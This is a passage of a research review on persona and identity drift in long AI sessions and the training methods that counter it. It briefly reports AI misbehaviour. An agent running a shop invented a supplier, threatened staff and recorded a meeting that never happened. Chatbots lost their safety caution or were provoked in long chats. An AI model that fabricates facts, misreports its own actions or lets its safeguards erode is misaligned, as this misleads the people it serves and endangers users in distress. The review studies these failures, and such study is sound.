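Ding and colleagues also tested a remedy of about 78 tokens, inserted once between the session and the question. They reminded the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, then asked for a shell command and showed the right format. After this exchange, nearly all the models scored close to 3.

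The reminder does less to correct drift than it seems to, because it more or less dictates the answers. A model that has just read "You don't have aesthetic preferences" will probably not name the kind of code it finds most beautiful. The reminder also did not return models to their starting point, but imposed a stricter manner than they have by default. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 after the reminder, and Opus 4.1, which had not drifted by this measure, rose from 0.93 to 2.77.

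To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers replaced the reminder with similarly structured exchanges on unrelated subjects. Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with nothing inserted, 1.90 after a request for short headings, 2.00 after one for unit conversions, and 2.16 after one for numbered lists. With the real reminder, it scored 2.91. Between a quarter and almost half of the improvement therefore came from any brief, orderly exchange just before the question. Stating the reminder twice, once before the session and once right before the question, worked as well as the full exchange, with a score of 2.99.

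For output formats, the wording of the inserted messages made no measurable difference. On four formats that the reminder did not mention, such as a table of comma-separated values, Sonnet 5 passed 82% of the time with no insertion, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the unit conversions. The insertions seem to act as a generic reset, in which a few tidy messages give the model a recent example of a tidy conversation to continue.

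Scores for manner stayed near the maximum for at least 100 messages after the reminder was inserted once, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. The four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower when the identity reminder was in the system prompt instead of a recent user message. This fits the idea that recent turns influence a model more than distant instructions, although the version in the user message also included the formatting example.

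### Reminding a simulated student

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested reminders on the opposite problem, a model that slips out of an assigned role. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them the student's. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 54 points.

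There were 200 conversations for each way of intervening and 200 with no intervention. Some reminders came after the 8th, 16th and 24th messages. Others came only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
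| Two-sentence reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift to appear before sending a reminder had no clear overall benefit over sending reminders on a schedule. The score crossed the threshold so often that these conversations usually had at least as many reminders as the scheduled ones. The reminder's content mattered much more than its timing. In the most successful version, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a few sentences about what to show more or less of.

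In that version, the model that wrote the instructions saw the same 18 symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so it could tailor them to what the judges would mark. The 87% figure may therefore overstate how much more convincing the student became. It also covers the decline only from the second check onward. The student had lost most of the missing eight points by then, before any intervention could take effect.

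The student's decline looks quite different from the shift in coding sessions. Without intervention, the score fell by roughly 8 points between the first two checks, then by about 2.4 at each later check, and was still falling at the end. This is much closer to the steady loss of facial likeness in *Custom Forcing*. Some of the decline may not be drift, though, because a student who has already described losing a homework sheet has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four messages.

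Reminders also wore off faster here. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a full restatement of the persona and fell by 5.2 over those without one, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. One likely reason is that the software removed each reminder after a single reply, whereas the reminder in ContextEcho stayed in the history. Another is that Ding and colleagues were pushing models toward a manner that training had already given them, while the simulated student had to keep resisting it.

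### Why coding looked safe on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* found that models stay close to their default character in coding conversations, which seems to contradict ContextEcho. Length is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, although the conversations in *The Assistant Axis* had at most 15 turns. Three of the four Claude models that Ding and colleagues tested with short histories had shifted within 25 messages, one of them after a single message.

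The settings differ more. *The Assistant Axis* used a simulated user who asked for help with code, while the donated sessions contain real projects, tool output and an agent that had been working with somebody for hours. The studies also took their measurements at different moments. *The Assistant Axis* recorded the network's activations while the model was helping with code, whereas the study of donated sessions told the model to set the code aside and asked about the model itself. A model can behave like an ordinary assistant while fixing a bug and still name a favourite language when asked.

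Ding and colleagues also compared the two measures directly on Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in *The Assistant Axis*. They gave it a coding history and then pushed its activations back toward the assistant end of the axis. The position on the axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. This was a small test at one layer, and they did not check whether the stronger pushes damaged the writing. Still, it suggests that the two studies measured different things and that both results can be right. Asking a model ContextEcho's questions at the end of 15-turn coding chats, while recording its activations, would show whether the setting matters too.

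### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

In February 2023, a week after opening its Bing chatbot to early users, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or let users provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports some of the results, including the chatbot telling one user that their marriage was unhappy and insisting to another that the year was still 2022.

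Microsoft responded by limiting each session to five question-and-answer exchanges and each user to 50 a day, according to its post *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. At the end of each session, the software cleared the context so that the model would not "get confused". Microsoft said that the great majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

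The limit shows that Microsoft blamed the conversation history, but not which part of it. People who kept going past 15 questions were often trying to unsettle the chatbot, so long sessions differed from short ones in more than length. Agents now work through thousands of messages at a time, and Microsoft's limit would have prevented sessions as long as those in ContextEcho.

### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

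In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March the agent, nicknamed Claudius, made up a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

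The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to the company's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After passing on this explanation, it went back to running the shop.

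Anthropic does not know what set this off or why it stopped. The episode looks rather like self-conditioning, because one invented fact led to others that supported it. The system prompt also gave Claudius some encouragement to act human. It described Claudius as a digital agent, but also as the owner of a vending machine with a home office. Unlike the models in ContextEcho, which rarely changed their answers about what they were, Claudius lost track of the fact that it was an AI. This is the most dramatic case of persona drift here, but the least useful for choosing between possible causes, because it happened once and nobody could rerun it with a different history.

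By December 2025 the shop was doing much better, and few weeks ended in a loss. *Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) credits newer models, better tools and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. But drift still occurred. Anthropic had given Claudius a manager, a second agent based on the same model, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Copies of Claude talking in closed loops had shown the same behaviour, but this time it happened in a working business. More forceful prompts eventually stopped it, though Anthropic doesn't say which instructions worked.

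### Safeguards in long conversations

The most serious case concerns people in distress. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT at first correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

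This admission is important because it concerns a deployed product, but OpenAI did not publish failure rates by conversation length with it. The cause is also unclear. The model may have lost its trained caution as the text grew longer, or a user may have gradually supplied reasons to set that caution aside.

The following month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The figure is encouraging, although OpenAI both chose the conversations and set the standard for a good answer.

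OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains within long conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how many failures remain. These tests also concern a somewhat different fault from the one OpenAI described in 2025, which was that a long history weakened the model's caution. Here the model has to make more use of the history, because a request may look harmless without what the user wrote an hour earlier.

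The same update added short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. Microsoft's approach treated clearing the context as the solution, but when a person is at risk, clearing it can remove information the model needs.

OpenAI's tests have also changed. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes mental-health tests in which a simulated user tries to lead the model astray. Unlike a fixed transcript, such a test can make the model continue from its own earlier replies, the condition under which exposure bias would appear.

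### What scale does for video

There is much less evidence from video products in use. In *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, Cai points out that in most later comparisons Self Forcing's videos break down after about a dozen seconds, a weakness its developers had acknowledged. Its teacher model could handle only about five seconds at a time. LingBot-World, a larger project, first trained a base model on about a minute of context, then distilled it into a faster one.

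Commercial systems seem to do much better. Cai spoke to members of the team behind a prominent world model and found that they had hardly thought about error accumulation. In Cai's experience, top commercial models can extend a video quite robustly, with visual collapse "pushed much farther out". Cai concludes that the base model matters most, and that research on small models may be solving a problem that scale will remove.

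Cai names no products and gives no durations, so this is an informed impression. It is plausible, since a larger model trained on longer clips should encounter fewer situations absent from its training data. But "scale" here covers several things, including more parameters, more data and longer training clips, and Cai's recent projects aim to give base models longer context. A company can also hide drift by offering only short clips or cutting often between shots.

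Cai's claim also covers only collapse, so a team that no longer worries about collapse may still have a problem with identity. The newest language models in ContextEcho write fluently through thousands of messages, yet Opus 5 shifted its manner more than any smaller or older model in the study. If video models follow the same course, larger ones will keep the picture sharp for much longer, but the person's identity may still drift.

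## Training models to stay consistent over long runs

Developers can also train against drift directly instead of relying on larger models. In most of these methods, the model generates its own history during training, and the training signal applies to what it produces next. The right target is hard to find because once a model has drawn a red jacket as orange, or let a gloomy character cheer up, no existing video or script shows what should come next.

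### From scheduled sampling to DAgger

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed an early version for text. At first the network continues from the true previous words, as in teacher forcing. As training goes on, the software replaces more and more of them with words the network generated itself. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) gives the procedure, which amounts to minimising

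loss = −Σ log p(y_t | ỹ_1, …, ỹ_(t−1)),

where y_t is the true next word. Each word ỹ in the history is the network's own with probability p, and otherwise the true one.

The method improved results on several tasks, and Bengio and colleagues used it in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition. But the target is always the true word for that position, even when it no longer fits what the network has written so far. Suppose the true caption is "a man rides a horse" and the network has written "a horse carries a". The target for the fifth word is still "horse", so the network learns to write "a horse carries a horse".

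DAgger avoids this problem because the expert responds to the situation the learner actually reached. The expert and the learner can also share control while they collect data. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the rule as

π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t,

where π* is the expert's way of acting, π̂_t is the learner's, and β_t is the expert's share in round t.

Ross and colleagues used a human expert for their driving game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. For video generation, there is no expert to consult on how the twentieth chunk should continue, and having a novelist correct every line of a simulated character would be slow. Later methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the expert.

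### Five seconds of self-made video

Self Forcing, the system by Huang and colleagues, uses a teacher model that evaluates the whole rollout. Based on the accounts in *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) and *One-Forcing* (2026), training works like this:

1. The student generates about five seconds of video chunk by chunk, with its own earlier chunks in the cache, just as it does in use.
2. The software adds noise to the rollout. Two other networks then each estimate a score, which is the direction in which to change the noisy video to make it more probable. The frozen teacher's score refers to the videos it learned to generate. The second network trains continually on the student's output, so its score refers to the student's videos.
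3. The software adjusts the student in the direction

s_teacher − s_student.

This is the distribution-matching loss. If the student's videos are more saturated than the teacher's, the two scores differ, and the difference points toward less saturation. The difference is zero once the two sets of videos have the same distribution.

The loss also avoids the problem in the horse example, because it matches the student's videos to the teacher's as a group. As *One-Forcing* notes, it doesn't prescribe a particular result for each sample of noise, so there is no equivalent of the fixed fifth word. According to *In-Context Forcing* (2026), the loss also doesn't constrain how the student works, so a teacher that makes all the frames of a clip at once can train a student that makes them in order.

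To save memory, the training software treats finished chunks as fixed when it computes the update. *Hindsight Forcing* (2026) points out that a fault in a later chunk therefore can't change the denoising steps that produced an earlier one. The student learns to continue from the history it has generated, but gets no direct signal to generate one that is easier to continue. The corrector for Clean Forcing does get such a signal, because it is penalized for errors in the next chunk.

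The larger limitation is that the teacher's window covers about five seconds, so training never includes errors that first appear in the tenth second. *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* (2026) describes two methods that address this. Context Forcing gives the teacher a longer context, while Self-Forcing++ has the student generate long videos and supervises short segments from them.

### Playing the mistakes backwards

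Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) do not use a teacher in *BAgger*. They noticed that a drifting video played backwards shows how to undo drift, because it starts with damaged frames and ends with clean ones.

The researchers first trained a model on 55,000 real clips. In each later round, the model generated 27,000 clips, each continuing a short real opening. The researchers reversed these clips, changed the captions to say so, and added them to the training set. Every clip lasted five seconds and had seven chunks. In the reversed clips, the first four chunks served only as history, and the loss applied to the last three. So the model learned to produce cleaner frames after worse ones without learning to produce the worse ones.

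In the tests, the models made 50-second videos. The drift scores again compare the first 20% of each video with the whole, and lower is better.

| Model | Drift in aesthetic quality | Drift in image quality | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 5.12 | 7.34 | 81 |
| Real clips only, with noise added to the history during generation | 7.83 | 12.27 | 76 |
| After round 1 | 4.84 | 11.83 | 62 |
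| After round 2 | 3.79 | 5.92 | 80 |
| After round 3 | 3.29 | 3.57 | 77 |

The first round made image quality drift more. The original model had oversaturated its pictures, and the retrained one overcorrected until they looked washed out. DAgger repeats its rounds because a corrected model makes new mistakes that the first batch of data doesn't cover.

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in video. The baseline used the same real clips and the same number of training steps, so the gain probably comes from the reversed rollouts. The baseline also had a less compute-intensive defence, because its training added random noise to the real frames in the history. According to *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026), adding noise only in training means that the model is later used with clean histories, which it rarely saw in training, while adding noise in use as well throws away information.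 Random noise is also a poor imitation of the largely systematic drift that Wang and colleagues measured.

The method is less suited to preserving identity. Oversaturated frames look wrong in much the same way in every video, so a model can learn to tone them down. But if a red jacket has turned orange, the reversed clip begins with an orange jacket, and nothing in its history shows that the jacket should be red, so the model could only learn that jackets sometimes change colour. Subject consistency still rose from 80.7 to 84.1, though general damage to the picture also affects that score.

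### Which seconds get a target

*LongForcing* (2026) examines which parts of a long video influence training and proposes a teacher trained on long clips. The student generates about 20 seconds (321 frames) instead of five (81 frames), and the teacher evaluates the full video.

| Method | Self-made video in training | Part with a target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | About 5 seconds | All of it | Teacher for short clips |
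| Self-Forcing++ | Longer than the teacher's window | Sampled short segments | Teacher for short clips |
| Po and colleagues | 5 seconds, reversed | Last three of seven chunks | Earlier, cleaner frames of the same video |
| *LongForcing* | About 20 seconds | All of it | Teacher for long clips |

*LongForcing* proves that checking many short segments of a video is weaker than checking the whole video. For example, suppose two machines each flip three coins, and one always gets an even number of heads while the other always gets an odd number. Someone who sees only two flips in a row can't tell the machines apart, because every pair of results is equally likely with both, yet the two never produce the same full sequence.

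Identity drift can go undetected in the same way. If a jacket was red a minute ago and is orange now, a teacher model given only the last five seconds has no red frames to compare against. A teacher given 20 seconds would detect the change only if enough of it happened within that time.

Longer rollouts also train the model to recover after going off track. The analysis in *LongForcing* resembles Miranda's account of language models that go off track and recover, in which a better chance of recovery means less time in a bad state. If a model rarely goes off track within five seconds, it can't learn much from five-second rollouts about how to recover.

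Training on longer sequences greatly reduced measured drift. After 59 seconds, text-to-video models trained on 81 frames had a drift score of 67.5, compared with 31.9 for those trained on 321. For interactive models, which respond to the player's actions, longer sequences lowered the score from 64.8 to 49.0. In a blind comparison covering both kinds of model, 20 people preferred the models trained on longer sequences in 72% of judgments and those trained on shorter ones in 16%.

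Longer rollouts didn't always help, though. Models trained on 161 frames did worse than those trained on 81 on several measures, including the overall score for 30-second videos (78.0 against 81.9). Each length used a separately trained teacher, so the experiment changed the teacher and its data along with the rollout. Training a student on five-second rollouts with the long-clip teacher would show how much of the gain comes from the teacher alone.

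Half of the drift score comes from a model that predicts human preferences and the other half from three kinds of colour fault, so it doesn't measure identity either. On VBench's subject consistency at 30 seconds, the 321-frame model scored 97.4 and the original Self Forcing scored 97.8. Self Forcing's videos also moved less, so its higher score doesn't show that it preserves people better. The evidence for longer supervision therefore mostly concerns picture quality.

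### Rewarding lines that stay in character

For dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues used a judge model in place of the expert. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a patient, a student or a conversation partner. The model held whole conversations with a second model. The judge scored each line 1 or 0 for prompt-to-line consistency, and this score was the reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then made rewarded lines more likely. The model generated each line based on the entire conversation so far, including its own earlier lines.

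Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, compared with the untrained model. It also stayed high in longer conversations. Reinforcement learning with PPO did better than both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues, and an offline method that learned from a fixed set of conversations. This ranking is consistent with exposure bias, since only PPO trained the model on conversations it was having at the time.

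The test used the same score that served as the reward in training, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly. A patient who mentions being depressed in every line would pass every time. As described earlier, a model trained this way did poorly when Kim and colleagues interviewed it about facts. The reward is also crude, since a 0 marks a line as failed without identifying which words were wrong or what the patient should have said.

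### A teacher that knows the character better

On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. The student still writes its own replies, but a teacher provides probabilities for every token, so the student can learn where a reply went out of character. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as student and teacher, but gives the teacher more information.

The teacher has a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, and the student has a summary of about 100. For Sherlock Holmes, the summary mentions his deductive skill and his friend Watson, while the full profile adds that he has published on tobacco ash and avoids emotional language. The student writes a reply from the summary and the conversation so far. The teacher reads the same conversation and computes how probable each possible token would be at each point in that reply, given the full profile. Training then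 moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

L = Σ_k [(1 − α_k) · KL(student ‖ teacher) + α_k · KL(teacher ‖ student)].

Here k is the position in the reply and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the teacher puts most of its probability on a few words, for example in a fact or a catchphrase, the weight α_k is low and the first term dominates. This term penalises the student for giving probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher. In greetings and small talk, the teacher spreads its probability over many words, so α_k is high. The second term then dominates and penalises the student for giving very low probability to wording the teacher might have used.

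The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Using the student's current weights instead lowered the CharacterBench score from 3.51 to 3.26, on a scale of 1 to 5, because the target kept shifting.

Training conversations ran for 20 turns at first and then for 40. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after four kinds of training, always giving it only the summary during the test:

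| Training | Consistency at 10 turns | Consistency at 60 turns | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Distillation on dialogues the student didn't write | Similar to reinforcement learning | | 16.5 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

The two methods that train on the model's own conversations lose the least, as Ross and colleagues' theory would suggest. But Xu and colleagues reimplemented the reinforcement learning method themselves, which weakens the comparison. They also ran each main comparison only once, so the small gap at ten turns could be chance, though the gap at 60 turns is much less likely to be.

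In the component tests, supervised fine-tuning scored 3.00 on CharacterBench. OSPD scored 3.51 when it trained on dialogues that the student had written and 3.29 when it trained on dialogues that the student hadn't written, so more than half of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning remained without self-generated history. These are average scores, so they don't show how much each part contributed to the slower decline over 60 turns.

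The teacher mostly adds facts. Before any training, the model scored 76.2 out of 100 with the full profile and 58.1 with the summary. The gap was 28.5 points for the character's knowledge and 12.8 for personality. Some of the training may therefore have taught the model who Holmes is rather than how to stay in character. Yet OSPD also did well with characters not used in training, scoring 3.44 in familiar genres and 3.32 in new ones, compared with 2.93 and 2.84 for supervised fine-tuning. This suggests the model also learned something general about playing a character from a short description.

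*History Forcing* (2026) uses a similar idea for video. A teacher predicts the same noisy chunk from the student twice, once with additional history and once without. The difference between the predictions isolates what the extra history contributes, and training uses this difference to adjust the student's target. OSPD instead gives its teacher a better description of the character.

### A teacher that doesn't see the student's replies

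The OSPD teacher is given the same conversation as the student, so if the character has already slipped, the teacher's predictions may slip too. Xu and colleagues used a judge model to filter out poor conversations, and it rejected 28% of the total. Filtering keeps the training target reliable, but it also removes some of the situations where the student most needs to recover.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, clean the teacher's history instead. They study tasks rather than personas. Models often solve a problem when the user states all of it at once but fail when the user reveals it over several turns. Across mathematics, tool calls, database queries and programming, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 79.3% when it got the full request at once and 52.8% when it got the request gradually. A model may guess at missing details early and keep its guess after the user has supplied the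 real ones.

Before looking at the training results, it helps to know whether the model's own replies really cause the trouble. Zheng and colleagues replayed conversations up to the final answer with the untrained model, either leaving its earlier replies in place or deleting them:

| Task | With its own replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
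| Mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 74.4% | 79.9% |

Because the user's messages and the model's weights were the same in both conditions, the comparison is strong evidence that the replies did harm, although deleting them also shortened the context. The programming result is only suggestive because that test had just 164 problems.

In training, the student writes each reply with its earlier replies in view. The teacher, again a slow-moving average of the student, sees only the user's messages up to that point. The objective closely resembles that of Clean Forcing. In simplified notation, Clean Forcing minimises the average of

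‖v_student(z, h_own) − v_teacher(z, h_clean)‖² / ‖v_teacher(z, h_clean) − v_teacher(z, h_own)‖²,

and MAIGO, for replies before the final answer, minimises

(1/n) Σ_i d(P_teacher(· | h_clean, ŷ_<i), P_student(· | h_own, ŷ_<i)).

The terms correspond as follows:

| Role in the objective | Clean Forcing | MAIGO |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished output, the same for both models | A noisy chunk z from a drifted video | The student's reply so far, ŷ_<i |
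| Student's history, h_own | Frames the model generated | User messages and the model's replies |
| Teacher's history, h_clean | Clean frames | User messages only |
| Teacher | The original model, frozen | A slow-moving average of the student |
| Prediction | Velocity v | Probabilities P for the next token |
| Measure of disagreement | Squared distance, relative to the original gap | Jensen–Shannon divergence d, averaged over n tokens |

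In both cases, the student has to predict from a flawed history what the teacher predicts from a clean one. The student and teacher must both continue the same unfinished output. When Wang and colleagues instead took the noisy chunk from a real video, the chunk could come from a different scene than the history, and drift got worse.

The rows on history don't show that Clean Forcing replaces bad frames with good ones, whereas MAIGO deletes the replies. Deletion works for MAIGO's tasks because the user's messages contain every requirement. Deleting all of a video model's frames would leave only the text prompt, and the prompt doesn't specify which woman is wearing the jacket.

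The two methods also treat large disagreements differently. Clean Forcing divides by the original gap, which stops the largest gaps from dominating. MAIGO goes further and gives less weight to replies where the student and teacher differ most, because the teacher's output may be unreliable there. Giving every reply equal weight instead lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points.

MAIGO raised accuracy on gradually revealed tasks from 52.8% to 66.1%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 53.0% and two kinds of reinforcement learning reached 55.2% and 57.6%. Each figure for a trained model is an average of four training runs. Accuracy on complete requests hardly changed, at 78.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by a similar amount on the gradually revealed tasks, from 50.7% to 66.1%.

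Some of this gain comes from also showing the teacher the whole task restated in one place for the final answer. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on the final answer, and not on earlier replies, accuracy was still 61.6%. The teacher's history also leaves out the student's replies in that test, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from the cleaner history and how much from the neater statement of the task.

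### Answering as if the context were clean

Consistency training extends the same principle to contexts the model didn't write. (It has nothing to do with the image generators called consistency models.) Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, start from a general objective,

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

where x is a request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two contexts around it, f is whatever should stay the same, and d measures the difference. If τ₁ is the clean history and τ₂ the model's own, the losses of Clean Forcing and MAIGO have this form too. But here the researchers choose the altered contexts, which include ones that lead a model to take on another identity.

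In the simplest variant, the model answers a question without any surrounding context, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer in the altered context. Other variants train the network to keep its internal activations or its attention the same in both cases.

For the identity test, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B-IT on 200 examples of a single persona, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, then tested it on 44 personas, 43 of them new. Matching the answers stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 identities, and it still behaved well with harmless personas. The model probably learned to give less weight to this kind of evidence about who it is, since training on one persona couldn't have taught it a separate defence for each of the others.

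Among the internal variants, matching one kind of activation also stopped the model from adopting identities, but made its behaviour worse with harmless personas. Matching attention gave only partial protection. In another test, a user rejected the model's answers for up to 20 turns, which can make Gemma models write as if distressed. Training on the answers almost removed this behaviour, while all three internal variants made it worse than it was without training. A method that works on a single altered prompt may therefore fail over a long run.

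This training protects the default assistant. OSPD does almost the reverse by teaching a model to adopt a character from a short description and keep it. A developer who wanted both would need the model to distinguish a role that the system prompt assigns from one that the context only suggests. Gautam and colleagues also cite work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing bad behaviour, because the model's own clean answer is the training target.

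### What a successful remedy proves

Training a model on history it generated itself often reduces drift, but that doesn't prove exposure bias caused the drift. For example, part of OSPD's training hides most of the character's details from the student model, which pushes it to store them in its weights. Given only a summary of the profile, the trained model kept 86% of its full-profile performance, compared with 71% after supervised fine-tuning. Details stored in the weights can't fade as the system prompt gets further away, so OSPD should also help if the cause is falling attention to the prompt, the explanation that Li, Liu and colleagues proposed.

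Consistency training poses a different problem for the diagnosis because it fixes a shift that exposure bias can't explain. In its identity test, the model changes character even though the contexts contain none of its own mistakes. Inference from context can explain this shift, and training fixes it at least as thoroughly as it fixes the others. Success in training therefore seems to show that a model's response to its context can change, whatever caused the bad response.

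Some drift remains even after this training. *Trajectory Forcing* suggests this is partly because Self Forcing and related methods still give the model only the final version of each earlier chunk and discard the steps that led to it. The remaining colour shift might come from that lost information, from the short training window, or from a small student model being unable to match a large teacher.

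The best evidence about causes comes from researchers who changed the history before they changed the model. Zheng and colleagues did this for tasks and Wang and colleagues for picture quality, and both then used training to target an effect they had already measured. None of the persona methods described here has that support. A similar experiment on personas would be fairly simple with the tools of OSPD and MAIGO. The teacher would see the student's short character summary and the user's messages, but not the student's out-of-character lines. If the student then stayed in character longer without getting a fuller profile, its own earlier lines would be the likely cause of the drift.

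## Does training for consistency transfer between media?

Clean Forcing trains a video model and MAIGO trains a language model with nearly the same objective, and both methods work. In this sense, consistency training transfers between media, although developers still train each model separately. Learned weights or directions could also transfer, so that those computed from text change what a model does with images. And a model that has learned to keep a face the same through a long series of pictures might, with no further training, also keep a persona the same through a long conversation. This last kind of transfer would be the best evidence that identity drift and persona drift share a mechanism.

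### Self-distillation for image editing

In September 2026, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, applied to image editors the approach that OSPD takes with fictional characters, where a better-informed copy of the model is its teacher. The version for editing, MT-OPSD, starts by having the editor make its own flawed material. The editor gets a clean picture and an instruction to leave everything unchanged, then gets its output back with the same instruction, several times over. Any difference from the original is the editor's own error. Training then alternates between two branches:

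1. In the identity branch, the editor must reproduce the flawed copy exactly. "Identity" here means "no change", not a person's likeness.
2. In the editing branch, the student gets the flawed copy and a real instruction e, while the teacher gets the clean original and the same instruction. Training reduces

‖v_student(x, flawed copy, e) − v_teacher(x, clean original, e)‖²,

where x is the student's half-finished picture and v is the predicted velocity.

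The identity branch trains the editor to preserve its input, including any errors already there. If a red jacket has already turned orange, the editor learns to keep it orange. This branch doesn't use the clean original as its target because the editor had difficulty learning to undo several rounds of errors in one step.

The test had 100 sessions of ten edits each. A session counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that every edit followed its instruction and stayed consistent with the picture before it. It counted as collapsed if two edits in a row produced visibly damaged pictures.

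| Editor | All ten edits succeed, before training | After | Collapsed by the tenth edit, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3% | 44% | 55% | 2% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 15% | 52% | 61% | 3% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 12% | 38% | 25% | 4% |

The benefit lasted well beyond the four or so rounds that the flawed copies usually went through in training. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 still did much better than the trained editing models, with 96% success and no collapses.

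When the Qwen editor was trained without the editing branch, no session succeeded and 80% collapsed, which is worse than with no training at all. Removing the identity branch instead raised success slightly, to 49%, but the editor made changes nobody had asked for, and its score for single edits fell from 4.49 to 3.88. In a third variant, the editor trained toward the teacher's finished pictures instead of matching the teacher on its own half-finished ones. Success fell back to 3%, so practice on flawed inputs is not enough by itself.

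These success rates depend heavily on the judge. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the FLUX editor with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Collapses still fell, from 47% of sessions to 16%, but success only rose from 9% to 10%. Training had also used GPT-4o to choose which versions of the student would become the new teacher, which may have fitted the editor to what GPT-4o rewards. The protection against collapse looks real, but the gain in successful sessions is much less certain.

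### Self Forcing for image editing

Dorfman and colleagues also adapted Self Forcing from video. During training, their image editor makes ten edits in a row on its own output. A frozen teacher evaluates each result using the original picture and a single request that combines all the instructions so far. The teacher in MAIGO gets a similar restatement of the whole task for the final answer, so the text and image methods keep the student's mistakes away from the teacher in much the same way.

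This study has better evidence on identity because it compares particular objects with how they looked at the start. Each of 252 photographs went through ten edits and contained one or two protected objects that no instruction could target. In photographs where enough of a protected object stayed clear of the edits, training reduced the object's DINOv2 distance to the original from 0.314 to 0.203. A judge's score for preserving everything else rose from 3.03 to 3.85 out of 5, and the editor followed instructions as well as before. However, simply copying back pixels that had hardly changed, without any training, did just as well on the protected objects, with a distance of 0.196.

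When the teacher was instead given the student's previous picture and only the current instruction, the preservation score fell to 2.28, below the untrained editor's score. The student apparently learns to keep the damage in a picture when the teacher works from the damaged version.

### Constructed sequences or rollouts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) report in *MTEdit* that constructed sequences of edits make better training data than rollouts, which seems to contradict all this. They used a commercial image model to draw four successive stages of an edited picture at once, in a two-by-two grid, and then cut the grid apart. The four stages share one context, so errors have less chance to build up from one to the next.

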